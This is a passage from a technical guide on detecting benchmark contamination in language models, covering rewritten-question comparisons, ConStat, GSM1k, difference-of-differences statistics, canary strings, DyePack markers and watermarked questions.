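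The report should give the count for every code, the match rate among attempts, and the lowest and highest possible match rates among all items, separately for the benchmark and the controls. To claim that the model matches the benchmark more often than the controls, the auditor should compare the benchmark's lowest possible rate with the controls' highest.

In the earlier example, the benchmark's range was 6% to 46%. If the model attempts 90 of 100 controls and matches one, the controls' range is 1% to 11%. The match rates among attempts are 10% for the benchmark and 1% for the controls, but the result is inconclusive because the ranges overlap. With 25 benchmark matches instead of 6, the finding would hold whatever the missing replies might have contained, because even the worst case, 25% against 11%, is significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test.

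## Comparing scores on original, rewritten and new questions

An auditor who suspects a score is inflated can test the model on the benchmark and on a set of similar questions it cannot have memorised, then compare the two results. She only has to mark each answer right or wrong, so text-only access is enough. The model is also less likely to refuse, because a request to solve a question is much more ordinary than a request to recite one.

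The comparison assumes that when a question changes, the score of a model that relies on memory drops more than the score of a clean model. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, states this assumption formally.

| Change | New version | What the model can no longer recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A boat has room for 14 vehicles. How many trips must it make to move 100? | The sentence |
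| Names and setting | A lift carries 14 guests per ride. How many rides do 100 guests need? | The sentence and the story |
| Numbers | A ferry carries 16 cars per crossing. How many crossings does it need for 100 cars? | The answer, which is now 7 |
| Option order | The same question, with 8 moved from option C to option A | The answer letter |
| New question | A tray holds 18 loaves. How many loaves are left over when a baker with 150 loaves fills 5 trays? | Everything specific to the item |

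When she changes the numbers, she should check that the original answer is not a likely mistake on the new question. With 12 cars per crossing, the right answer is 9, but a model that divides 100 by 12 and rounds down gets 8, the same as the original answer. With 16 cars, rounding down gives 6, so an answer of 8 would suggest that the model remembered the original.

A lower score on the changed questions may only mean that they are harder, and most of the work in this kind of test goes into ruling that out.

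### ConStat: using other models to correct for difficulty

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as artificially high performance on a benchmark that does not generalise to similar questions. This definition includes cases in which nothing leaked, such as when a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score.

Their test needs a reference benchmark, which resembles the original, and a set of reference models:

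1. Run the reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Fit a smooth curve, H, that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original.
3. Run the tested model M on both, and calculate how far its original score exceeds the expected one:

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M))

4. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the models and the questions, to get a p-value and a lower limit for δ.

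S_D(M) and S_ref(M) are the model's scores on the original and reference benchmarks. In the formal definition, H = F_D⁻¹ ∘ F_ref, where F_D and F_ref are the cumulative distributions of the reference models' scores. H therefore maps the model's score on the reference benchmark to the score with the same rank on the original.

Suppose three reference models score 40%, 55% and 70% on the reference benchmark, and 46%, 60% and 74% on the original. The original is slightly easier, so a clean model that scores 55% on the reference benchmark should score about 60% on the original. If the tested model scores 55% on the reference benchmark and 71% on the original, δ is 11 points.

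The meaning of a gap in scores depends on the reference benchmark. If a model does worse on rewordings of the same questions, it probably depends on their exact wording. If it does well on rewordings but worse on new questions of the same kind, its advantage is limited to the benchmark's questions. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both the rewordings and the new questions. They also tried existing benchmarks for the same skill as references, such as MathQA for GSM8K.

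Dekoninck and colleagues validated ConStat by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on leaked questions in 70 runs. They discarded nine runs that ended badly. Of the other 61 models, 46 had trained on the exact questions and 15 on rewordings. ConStat flagged 89.1% of the 46 when the reference benchmark contained rewordings, and 98.4% of all 61 when it contained new questions. The best of the other tests flagged 84.8% and 70.5%, respectively, although the researchers had tuned its threshold on questions known to be unseen. ConStat's estimates of score inflation closely matched the true values, with an r² of 0.94.

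All 61 models had trained on leaked material, so the 98.4% does not show how often ConStat flags a clean model. As in the CDD studies, fine-tuning probably made the contamination easier to detect.

Dekoninck and colleagues then applied the test to published models, using 20 reference models and a random guesser. Using new questions as the reference, they estimated score inflation of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC (science questions), and 3.4 points for the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). Meta had itself reported contamination of Llama 2 on HellaSwag, which supports the last result. No reference model did significantly worse on questions that were only reworded.

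The comparisons between different benchmarks are much less reliable. Comparing GSM8K with MathQA produced an estimate that Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by 36.4 points. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the MathQA test required an immediate choice among options. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference in format explains the result.

If a leading commercial model scores higher than every reference model, the auditor has no data for that part of the curve and has to extrapolate. The reference models may also be contaminated, which lowers the estimate of the tested model's contamination. If the tested model wrote the new questions, they may be unusually easy for it.

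### Newly written questions

GSM1k avoids that last problem because people wrote all of its 1,205 questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned it to match GSM8K closely, and they describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They gave annotators three GSM8K examples and a target number of steps, then selected questions so that the sizes of the answers matched too.

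Three checks tested how well the new GSM1k questions match the original GSM8K questions. First, 19 people who had not written any questions tried to pick out the one GSM1k question among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Second, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new questions seem no harder. Third, two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though this is a weak check because models of that age solve very few such problems.

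Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had clearly learned some arithmetic as well.

The Mistral result agrees with ConStat's, but ConStat found no significant inflation for Phi-2 when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions. One possible reason is that Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on synthetic text, which may have made model-written questions easier for it.

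Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so it is no longer a safe control for current models. They had to send the questions to commercial APIs, so they held back a few in case a provider trained on the rest. An auditor who writes her own questions could also hold some back.

Recurring exams are an easier source of new questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the contests' release and compared the results with those from the previous year's contests. It used human results to correct for differences in difficulty. If a model's 2025 score would put it at the 90th percentile of contestants, its expected 2024 score is the 90th-percentile score from that year. ConStat makes the same correction using reference models instead of people.

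On the AIME, many models' 2024 scores were 10 to 20 points higher than expected, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. On the HMMT, a less prominent contest, the excess was much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that leading models had trained on AIME 2024.

That is probably right for QwQ, but 10 points is not much on an exam with 30 questions. For a model that scores 80%, their formula gives a margin of about 7 points, because it counts four attempts at each question as 120 independent answers. If the model always succeeds or always fails on each question, there are only 30 independent answers, and the margin is 14 points. The large number of models above the line only partly makes up for this small sample, since they all took the same two exams. If the 2024 questions suited language models better than they suited people, every model's score would look inflated.

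These contests have become too easy for such a comparison to reveal much. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), an update on MathArena, calls the original competitions saturated and reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on questions from recent research papers. A model that scores 98% on a new exam could score at most two percentage points higher on an equally hard old exam it had memorised. An auditor of a current model therefore needs harder questions, but research-level questions have no ranking of human contestants that could be used to correct for difficulty.

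### Changing existing questions

Rewriting questions is easier than writing them from scratch, and it pairs each original question with a rewritten one. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students make two versions of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The simple version has a different answer but needs the same method, while the hard version looks similar to the original but needs a more difficult method.

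Huang and colleagues rewrote 164 problems from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately train on, and 115 from its test set, which they should not. If training on the exact problems helps, simple rewrites should lower scores more on the training set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original problems and on the simple rewrites.

| Model | Training half: original / rewritten | Test half: original / rewritten | Extra drop on training half |
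|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 / 7.3 | 5.2 / 7.8 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 / 35.4 | 24.3 / 26.1 | 11.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 / 93.3 | 94.8 / 97.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 / 57.3 | 67.0 / 60.0 | −1.5 |

MetaMath, whose developers built its fine-tuning data partly from MATH's training problems, lost most of its score when the numbers changed. This shows that the comparison can detect heavy exposure. The Llama result also suggests exposure, but its 95% margin is about 15 points because there were so few problems. The small differences for the two stronger models could mean that they memorised neither half, saw both, or could solve the problems anyway.

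The hard versions lowered every model's score, for example from 94.3% to 78.5% for o1-mini. They are harder by design, so the drop is little evidence of memorisation, but the wrong answers are more informative. One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and each must sit next to the previous speaker, which gives 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. Those are about eight and five errors, so the percentages are rough.

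An auditor can check for memorized answers without reading any reasoning, by counting how often a wrong answer to a changed question matches the original answer. She should compare the count with that of a model too old to have seen the benchmark, since a model that hasn't memorized the original answer can still give it by overlooking the new condition.

*AlgoBench* (2026) compares scores on original and rewritten programming problems from different years. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020, 38.2 points more than for the rewritten versions. On problems from 2024, it solved 63.8% of the originals, and the gap was 23.1 points. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so most of that year's problems were probably new to it. The 2024 gap therefore seems to exist mostly because the rewrites were harder. The 15.1-point difference between the two gaps is a plausible estimate of how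 much contamination inflated the 2020 score, but only if rewriting made old and new problems harder by the same amount.

Gaps of this size still appear in current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on MaxxBench, which slightly changes the requirements or starting code of those tasks. Their scores were 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on MaxxBench, respectively. With 89 tasks, the margin of error on such a difference can be as large as 15 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The changed requirements may also have been harder to meet.

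### Rewriting whole code repositories

Chen and colleagues, whose recall study found signs of memorised SWE-bench solutions, also tested whether familiarity raises scores. Their method, SchrodingerRepo, changes how a repository looks while leaving the bug and the tests alone. It makes four kinds of change:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and a second one checks that no requirement is missing.
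2. The system replaces the repository's own names and file paths. For example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. It translates the agent's commands back, so the real code still runs.
3. It reorders functions and classes within the files that the gold patch touches.
4. It rewrites the code near the fix in a different style with the same behaviour, including the bug.

For the last two changes, the tests that passed before had to keep passing, and the tests for the bug had to keep failing. Reviewers also inspected 100 examples of each kind of change. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

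| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names and paths replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Code reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the fix rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the largest drop, falling 14.4 points from 56.7% to 42.3%. However, Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. A smaller drop on the other 200 tasks would have linked the loss to recall.

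Replacing the names caused most of the drop in performance. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, though it submitted the same patch both times. One explanation is that the agent remembered the original code. Another is that `LedgerSuite` is a bad name for a database query, and any programmer would work more slowly in a repository full of bad names.

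To test whether the changes made tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues applied all four to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. If they did, the model's score should have fallen on these tasks too, but it was 17.27% both before and after the changes. Without this control, the experiment would show only that models do worse on strange-looking code.

The control is weaker than the identical scores suggest, because it covers only one of the four models and 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks after the changes. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide. The number of actions is somewhat better evidence, since the changes raised it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

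Even if the control is right, the result concerns familiarity with the repositories, which a model can gain without seeing the benchmark.

### Removing the suspect items

An auditor can also leave the items unchanged and split them into those the model probably saw and those it probably did not. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for bug-fixing benchmarks. It first checks whether the model can complete rare code that recurs within a repository. For example, if a model that had never seen the repository would succeed 10% of the time, seven successes in 20 attempts would give a p-value of about 0.002. It then checks whether the benchmark's fix was still in the public code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, it counts the item as contaminated.

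On three open models with known training data, the method's AUC was about 0.9. After Wu and colleagues removed the flagged items from two benchmarks, the success rates of the ten leading submissions fell by more than 20% of their original values on medium-difficulty tasks. They also report that the effect shrank from 40% for 2023 submissions to 5% for 2025 ones.

The removed items may differ from the rest in other ways. A small, clean fix is more likely to stay in a repository for years and is also easier to write. The auditor can check for this by scoring a model whose training ended before the fixes existed. If its success rate falls by the same amount when those items are removed, the remaining items are simply harder.

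### Consistency across paraphrases and sessions

Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 15 of 100 questions wrong after rewording that it had previously got right, and 15 right that it had previously got wrong, its accuracy stays the same although 30 results changed. CAP, a method by Zhao, Li and Yang (2024), therefore measures how consistent a model remains when the auditor paraphrases a question. Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Verification* that the result depends on the quality of the paraphrases, since a careless one can change the correct answer.

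An auditor who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing 90% consistency from 80%, at the 5% significance level, needs about 200 benchmark items and 200 controls. With 20 of each, the auditor would usually miss a difference of that size.

Song's own method, Cross-Context Verification, repeats the same coding task in separate sessions. Each attempt starts with a new conversation and a clean copy of the repository, without the later history that contains the fix. Like CDD, the method relies on remembered answers varying less than worked-out ones. The contamination score is:

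CS = 0.5 · g + 0.3 · (1 − d) + 0.2 · (1 − σ)

Here g is the average similarity to the gold patch, σ is the standard deviation of that similarity, and d is the diversity among the attempts. Song treats scores of 0.6 or more as contaminated.

Song reports perfect separation between contaminated and genuine solutions, with p ≈ 0.012. But the experiment had only nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted five times each. The significance test also compared groups that were defined by their scores. "Contaminated" meant a score of at least 0.6, so the test was certain to find perfect separation.

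A fairer test would use the labels that Song assigned before the experiment. The three tasks labelled as suspects, because other models had reproduced their fixes, scored 1.00, 0.96 and 0.51. The other six scored between 0.37 and 0.64. A suspect scored higher than a non-suspect in 16 of the 18 possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.89 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.048. All three tasks meant as clean controls passed, but with only three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 63%.

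The two high-scoring tasks are the Django tasks from OpenAI's published GPT-5.2 and Gemini transcripts. Their fixes are only a few lines long, so identical replies are weak evidence, but the similarity to the gold patch is stronger evidence. Song writes that the patches applied correctly and passed the tests in all ten runs, though the model had not seen the repository. The low-scoring suspect is the Astropy task, for which OpenAI's transcript contained evidence of little more than knowledge of the old code.

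Song also found that the model began the suspicious replies with the patch and the others with an analysis. This clue helps little with models whose reasoning is hidden, since their visible replies may begin with the patch in either case.

### Calculating a difference of differences

The control in SchrodingerRepo suggests a general design. The auditor rewrites the benchmark items and a set of new questions in the same way, then subtracts the drop in accuracy on the new questions from the drop on the benchmark. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on 500 benchmark items and from 78% to 77% on 200 new questions, the difference of differences is (80 − 70) − (78 − 77) = 9 percentage points.

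If all four scores came from independent samples, each would contribute p(1 − p)/n to the variance, where p is the accuracy and n the number of items:

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.77 × 0.23/200) = 0.0498

The 95% interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 4.98, or about −0.8 to 18.8 points. It includes zero, so the auditor cannot rule out that the extra drop on the benchmark is due to chance.

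However, the samples are not independent, because each rewritten item has an original. Most easy items stay easy and most hard ones stay hard, which removes much of the noise. For paired items, the variance of a drop depends only on the items whose result changed:

Variance = (b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n²

Here b is the number of items that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right.

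A study unrelated to contamination shows how much pairing can help. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave a model the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two different selections of code. It solved 234 tasks with one selection and 196 with the other, a difference of 7.6 points. The results differed on only 108 tasks, 73 solved only with the first selection and 35 only with the second, whereas about 247 would be expected to differ if the results were independent. Using the pairing reduces the margin of error on the difference from 6.1 points to 4.0.

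In the example, suppose 80 benchmark items went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, while 20 controls went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The table shows how pairing and additional controls affect the interval. Its figures for 500 paired controls are based on an assumed 50 changes from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right.

| Controls | Treated as independent | Paired |
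|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.8 to 18.8 | 1.7 to 16.3 |
| 500 | 1.6 to 16.4 | 3.5 to 14.5 |

Pairing the existing results helps about as much as collecting 300 more controls, and it requires no new data. Without pairing, the auditor would need at least 255 controls to exclude zero. Pairing is impossible for newly written tests such as GSM1k, because their questions have no originals.

If she asks a question several times or writes several variants of it, she should average the results and count them as one item. The two starting scores should also be similar, as they are here, because if a model solves few controls, its score on them can't fall much.

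For GPT-5.4-mini's results in SchrodingerRepo, the calculation gives 11.2 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 22.9 if the scores are treated as independent. Pairing the scores by task would probably narrow the interval enough to exclude zero, but that requires the result for each task.

### Other explanations for a drop

Even a clear difference of differences may have a cause other than memory, because rewriting can affect the two groups unequally, for example if the benchmark items are long word problems and the controls are short equations. To check for this, the auditor should have people solve a sample from each of the four sets, as the GSM1k team did for two sets. She can also run models that predate the benchmark. If they show the same extra drop, rewriting probably made the benchmark items harder.

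Models can also be brittle, failing after small changes to questions they have never seen. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single irrelevant clause lowered scores on GSM8K by up to 65%. An auditor who added such clauses only to benchmark items could easily mistake brittleness for contamination. Adding them to new questions as well measures how much a model's score drops on questions it can't have memorized.

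Faulty questions are another risk, because people and language models both make mistakes when they write them. While building GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues discarded about a third of the 2,108 initial problems because a second person got a different answer. If 5% of the rewritten questions have a wrong reference answer, a model that solves 80% of the questions correctly will score only about 76%. ConStat partly corrects for this, because the same errors lower the reference models' scores.

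Errors in the original benchmark's answer key can help reveal contamination. When the reference answer is wrong, a clean model will usually be marked wrong, while a contaminated one may repeat the error. If a model often gives the same odd wrong answers as the key, and models from other developers do not, memorization is a likely explanation.

Contamination can raise scores on the rewrites too, and the comparison then underestimates the inflation or misses it. Memorising a worked solution to the ferry question still helps a model when the number of cars changes. On GSM8K, ConStat's average estimate of the inflation, for the models it had detected as contaminated, was 2.28 times as large with new questions as with rewordings, so the rewordings revealed less than half of the effect. Training on paraphrased items makes rewordings even less useful. New questions that need a different approach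 are safer, which is why Balunovic and colleagues prefer fresh contests to altered problems.

The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't exposed to the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K either because their developers filtered the data better or because the models had become good enough not to need the leaked answers. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

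## Planting markers in a benchmark before it is published

Every test described so far estimates what a clean model would have done from controls that may not match the benchmark. Someone who has not yet published a benchmark can avoid this problem by building a random choice into it. Suppose she rolls a ten-sided die to decide which of ten answers to print next to a question. A model that was not trained on the file has a one-in-ten chance of giving that answer, whatever its size, training data or answer biases, because nothing in its training depended on the roll.

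The auditor then calculates the false-positive rate from how often other randomly drawn markers would have produced as many matches. Because this does not require retraining the model, Zhang, Das and colleagues accept random markers as proof of training, though they reject most other evidence.

### Canary strings

The simplest marker is a canary string, a unique string that the benchmark's author puts in every file. According to *BetterBench* (2024), which sets out good practice for AI benchmarks, developers can search their training data for the string and remove the documents that contain it, and benchmark authors can use it to identify models whose developers did not do so. Each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, has such a string, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

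The random part is typically an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. A model has less than one chance in 10³⁶ of guessing it, so if web search is off, a correct reply is practically proof that the model saw the string somewhere. Partial recall can be enough. If the auditor supplies the first 16 digits and the model gets the next four right, the chance of a lucky guess is 1 in 16⁴, or 1 in 65,536. The chance of at least one lucky guess in ten attempts is about 1 in 6,600.

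Several released models can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4. Alice Blair's *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude Opus 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

For GPT-4, the string correctly indicated a leak. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states in a footnote that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. jmason.ie reports that the base model could also recall large portions of code from 4 of 19 tasks. For the other 15 tasks, the string alone does not show whether the model had seen the test items.

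The Gemini case is less clear. In an earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair took the canary string as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company filters its data by searching for the benchmarks' contents, not for canary strings. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, points out that the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. Google's filter would keep such a post if it contained no test questions.

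Blair replied that such a filter misses discussions of test questions and any benchmark that Google did not think to include. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini answered that the filter should catch discussions that include the questions. Either way, the string can prove only that the model trained on some page containing it. To show that the page also contained test items, the auditor needs one of the earlier tests, such as completion.

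Many later benchmarks extended the BIG-bench string to make their own, so that existing filters would catch them too. This makes auditing harder, because a model that recites the shared part could have learned it from any of these benchmarks. An author who wants a string that can serve as evidence should generate a new one and keep it only in the benchmark's files.

If a model can't recite the string, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the test items. Someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. BIG-bench's string is in every task and on many other pages, so models probably recall it much more easily than they would a string from one small file.

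### DyePack: wrong answers chosen at random

A marker in the answers is closer to what the auditor wants to know about. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, mix a few deliberately mislabelled questions into the benchmark. The name comes from the dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. The procedure is:

1. Choose several short trigger phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!" or "Go with your gut feeling."
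2. Divide the possible replies into groups. For a multiple-choice benchmark, these are the answer options.
3. For each phrase, pick one group at random as its target.
4. Add each phrase to a set of questions, and give the target as the correct answer to all of them, whether or not it is.
5. Shuffle these questions into the ordinary ones and publish the file.
6. Later, put the marked questions to a model and find its most common answer for each phrase. If that is the target, count a match.

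In the ferry benchmark, the author might add "Find the hidden gem!" to 20 questions and randomly choose option C as their target answer. A model that trained on the file may learn to answer C whenever it sees the phrase. Testing eight phrases with 20 questions each takes 160 requests, and the auditor needs only the answer letters.

A model may have a favourite option, and it may react to a phrase like "Go with your gut feeling" in some consistent way. Neither affects the error rate, because the author drew the targets without regard to the model. With K possible targets, a clean model has a 1/K chance of a match on each phrase, and the draws are independent. For B phrases, the chance of at least τ matches is therefore:

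P(matches ≥ τ) = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = τ to B

Here C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. For eight phrases and ten targets, the chance of six or more matches is the sum of three terms:

- Exactly six: 28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² = 0.00002268
- Exactly seven: 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 = 0.00000072
- All eight: 0.1⁸ = 0.00000001

The total is 0.0000234, so a clean model would match six or more targets about 2.3 times in 100,000. The table gives the chance for other thresholds.

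| Matches out of 8 | Chance for a clean model |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57% |
| 2 or more | 19% |
| 3 or more | 3.8% |
| 4 or more | 0.50% |
| 5 or more | 0.043% |
| 6 or more | 0.0023% |

A single phrase would be much weaker, since one clean model in ten would match it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of each dataset with marked questions and fine-tuned the models on the modified dataset for one pass. The datasets were MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of MMLU; Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks; and Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. For Alpaca, the target was an opening phrase such as "Ah, an interesting one!" The table shows the number of matches out of eight.

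| Training data | Contaminated models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Alpaca | 4 for Llama 2, 8 for the others | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro mixed with 3.5 times as much Big-Bench-Hard | 5 to 8 | 0 to 1 |

The same training inflated the models' scores. Llama 2's accuracy on the unmarked MMLU-Pro questions rose from 16% to 62%.

The paper's headline false-positive rate for MMLU-Pro, 0.000073%, belongs to a threshold of seven matches, which is the number that the weakest contaminated model happened to reach. An auditor has to choose the threshold before she sees the results. Four matches would have caught every contaminated model in the table, at a false-positive rate of 0.5% with ten possible targets and 1.8% on Big-Bench-Hard, which has seven. (For four of eight on Alpaca, the paper prints 5.02%, but its own formula gives 0.502%.)

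These results are stronger evidence about fine-tuning than about pre-training. The mixed dataset had only 1.6 million tokens, and Cheng and colleagues lacked the computing power to try billions. In a pre-training dataset of trillions of tokens, a few hundred marked questions could be too few to change a model's answers. The models also answered without reasoning first. A current model that works through each question may give the right answer despite having seen the wrong one, and the auditor would then miss the leak. DyePack would also miss a leak of the questions without their answers.

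The low false-positive rate applies to one model at a time. Several clean models may share the same habits, and an unlucky draw of targets would then flag them all. With Alpaca, one of the ten possible targets is "none of these opening phrases". Nearly every clean model replies this way and so matches whenever the author draws that target. An auditor who tests 20 models can still use the Bonferroni correction, which works for dependent results. At six matches, the chance of any false accusation among the 20 is below 20 × 0.0023%, or about 0.05%.

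### Publishing one of several right answers

DyePack's marked questions cannot measure ability. In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, Ishida and colleagues (2025) avoid wrong answers by writing questions with several correct ones. The benchmark's author picks one of these answers at random and publishes it as the only answer in the key.

The ferry question could become: "A ferry carries 14 cars per crossing. Work out how many crossings it needs for 100 cars, then add either 0 or 1, as you like." Both 8 and 9 are correct. The author tosses a coin to choose between them and publishes 9 as the answer. A clean model that solves the problem perfectly will match the key only half the time, because nothing in the question indicates that the key is 9.

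On a benchmark of such questions, the best expected score for a clean model is 50%. A score well above that is evidence that information about the key has reached the model. Suppose a model matches the key on 120 of 200 questions. A clean model that solved them all would match 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. The exact chance of 120 or more is:

Σ C(200, i) / 2²⁰⁰, summed from i = 120 to 200 ≈ 0.003

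A clean model that gets some questions wrong is even less likely to reach 120, so 0.003 is an upper limit.

This result also supports the claim that the score is inflated. The model scored 60%, and a clean model's expected score is at most 50%, so the estimated inflation is at least 10 percentage points. After allowing for chance, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 4 points.

A weaker model can be contaminated and still score below the 50% ceiling. A model that can solve 70% of the questions on its own has to memorise about 38% of the key to score 60%, whereas a model that can solve all of them has to memorise only 20%. The author can detect more of these cases by counting only the questions on which the model gave one of the two correct answers. Suppose a model does this on 150 of 200 questions and matches the key on 95. Its overall score is 47.5%, which is below the ceiling, but a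 clean model would match the key on 95 or more of those 150 questions less than once in 1,000 tries.

The published key also hides the real answer. Someone who reads only "9" in the key can't tell whether the ferry needs 8 crossings or 9. Training on the file therefore helps a model less than training on one with an ordinary key would.

Planting markers this way makes the benchmark noisier for everyone but its author. Two models that solve 80% and 70% of the problems will score about 40% and 35%, so the gap between them halves and takes about five times as many questions to detect. The author can avoid this by accepting either correct answer when she scores models herself, but outside users have only the published key. Some questions are also hard to adapt. "In which year did the war end?" has one answer, and adding an instruction to choose between two numbers makes it partly a test of following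 instructions.

### Watermarked rewording

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put the marker in the wording of the questions. A language model rewrites each question before publication. At every token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the software raises the probability of those tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but the rewritten question contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

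One original question asks what, together with mass, determines how fast an object accelerates. An ordinary rewording had 47% green tokens, compared with 73% for a rewording with a strong watermark: "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?"

To test a model, someone feeds it the published question and records its most likely next token at every position, given the question's real text up to that point. The author then uses her key to count how many of these predictions are green. A clean model should score about 50%, because it makes each prediction before seeing the question's next token, and the green list at that position is effectively a random half of the vocabulary. A model that has learned the question's wording will tend to predict its green tokens. To keep the predictions independent, the test counts each combination of preceding tokens and prediction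 only once.

Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and inserted three watermarked benchmarks up to 16 times. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points and the p-value of the test. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions.

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.13 |
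| 4 | 4.3 / 0.001 | 3.1 / 0.06 | 5.1 / 0.000002 |
| 8 | 9.5 / 0.000003 | 9.9 / 0.00003 | 10.2 / below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | 18.2 / below 10⁻¹² | 24.9 / below 10⁻¹² | 23.5 / below 10⁻¹² |

Leaks that inflate scores more are also easier to detect, so a leak too weak for the test to detect probably raised the score by only a few points. These results are also stronger evidence than DyePack's about exposure during pre-training, although the models were small.

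However, the paper wrongly describes its p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean. A p-value of 0.001 means that a clean model would produce such a result once in 1,000 tests. The probability that a particular model is clean also depends on how likely it was to be contaminated before the test was run.

The test needs the model's top choice of token at every position of the supplied text, but not the token probabilities. Commercial APIs do not return these choices, so the auditor would have to request them one position at a time, which rarely works through a chat interface without prefill.

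The number of requests needed is also a serious obstacle, because each prediction carries very little signal. On ARC-Easy, after the model had trained on 16 copies of the benchmark, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. With only 1,000 predictions, the same 53% would give a p-value of about 0.03. For closed models, Sander and colleagues expect the developer to run the test. The developer could send its model's predictions to the benchmark's author, who would count the green tokens without revealing her key, but she would have to trust that the predictions are genuine.

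### Keeping other versions private

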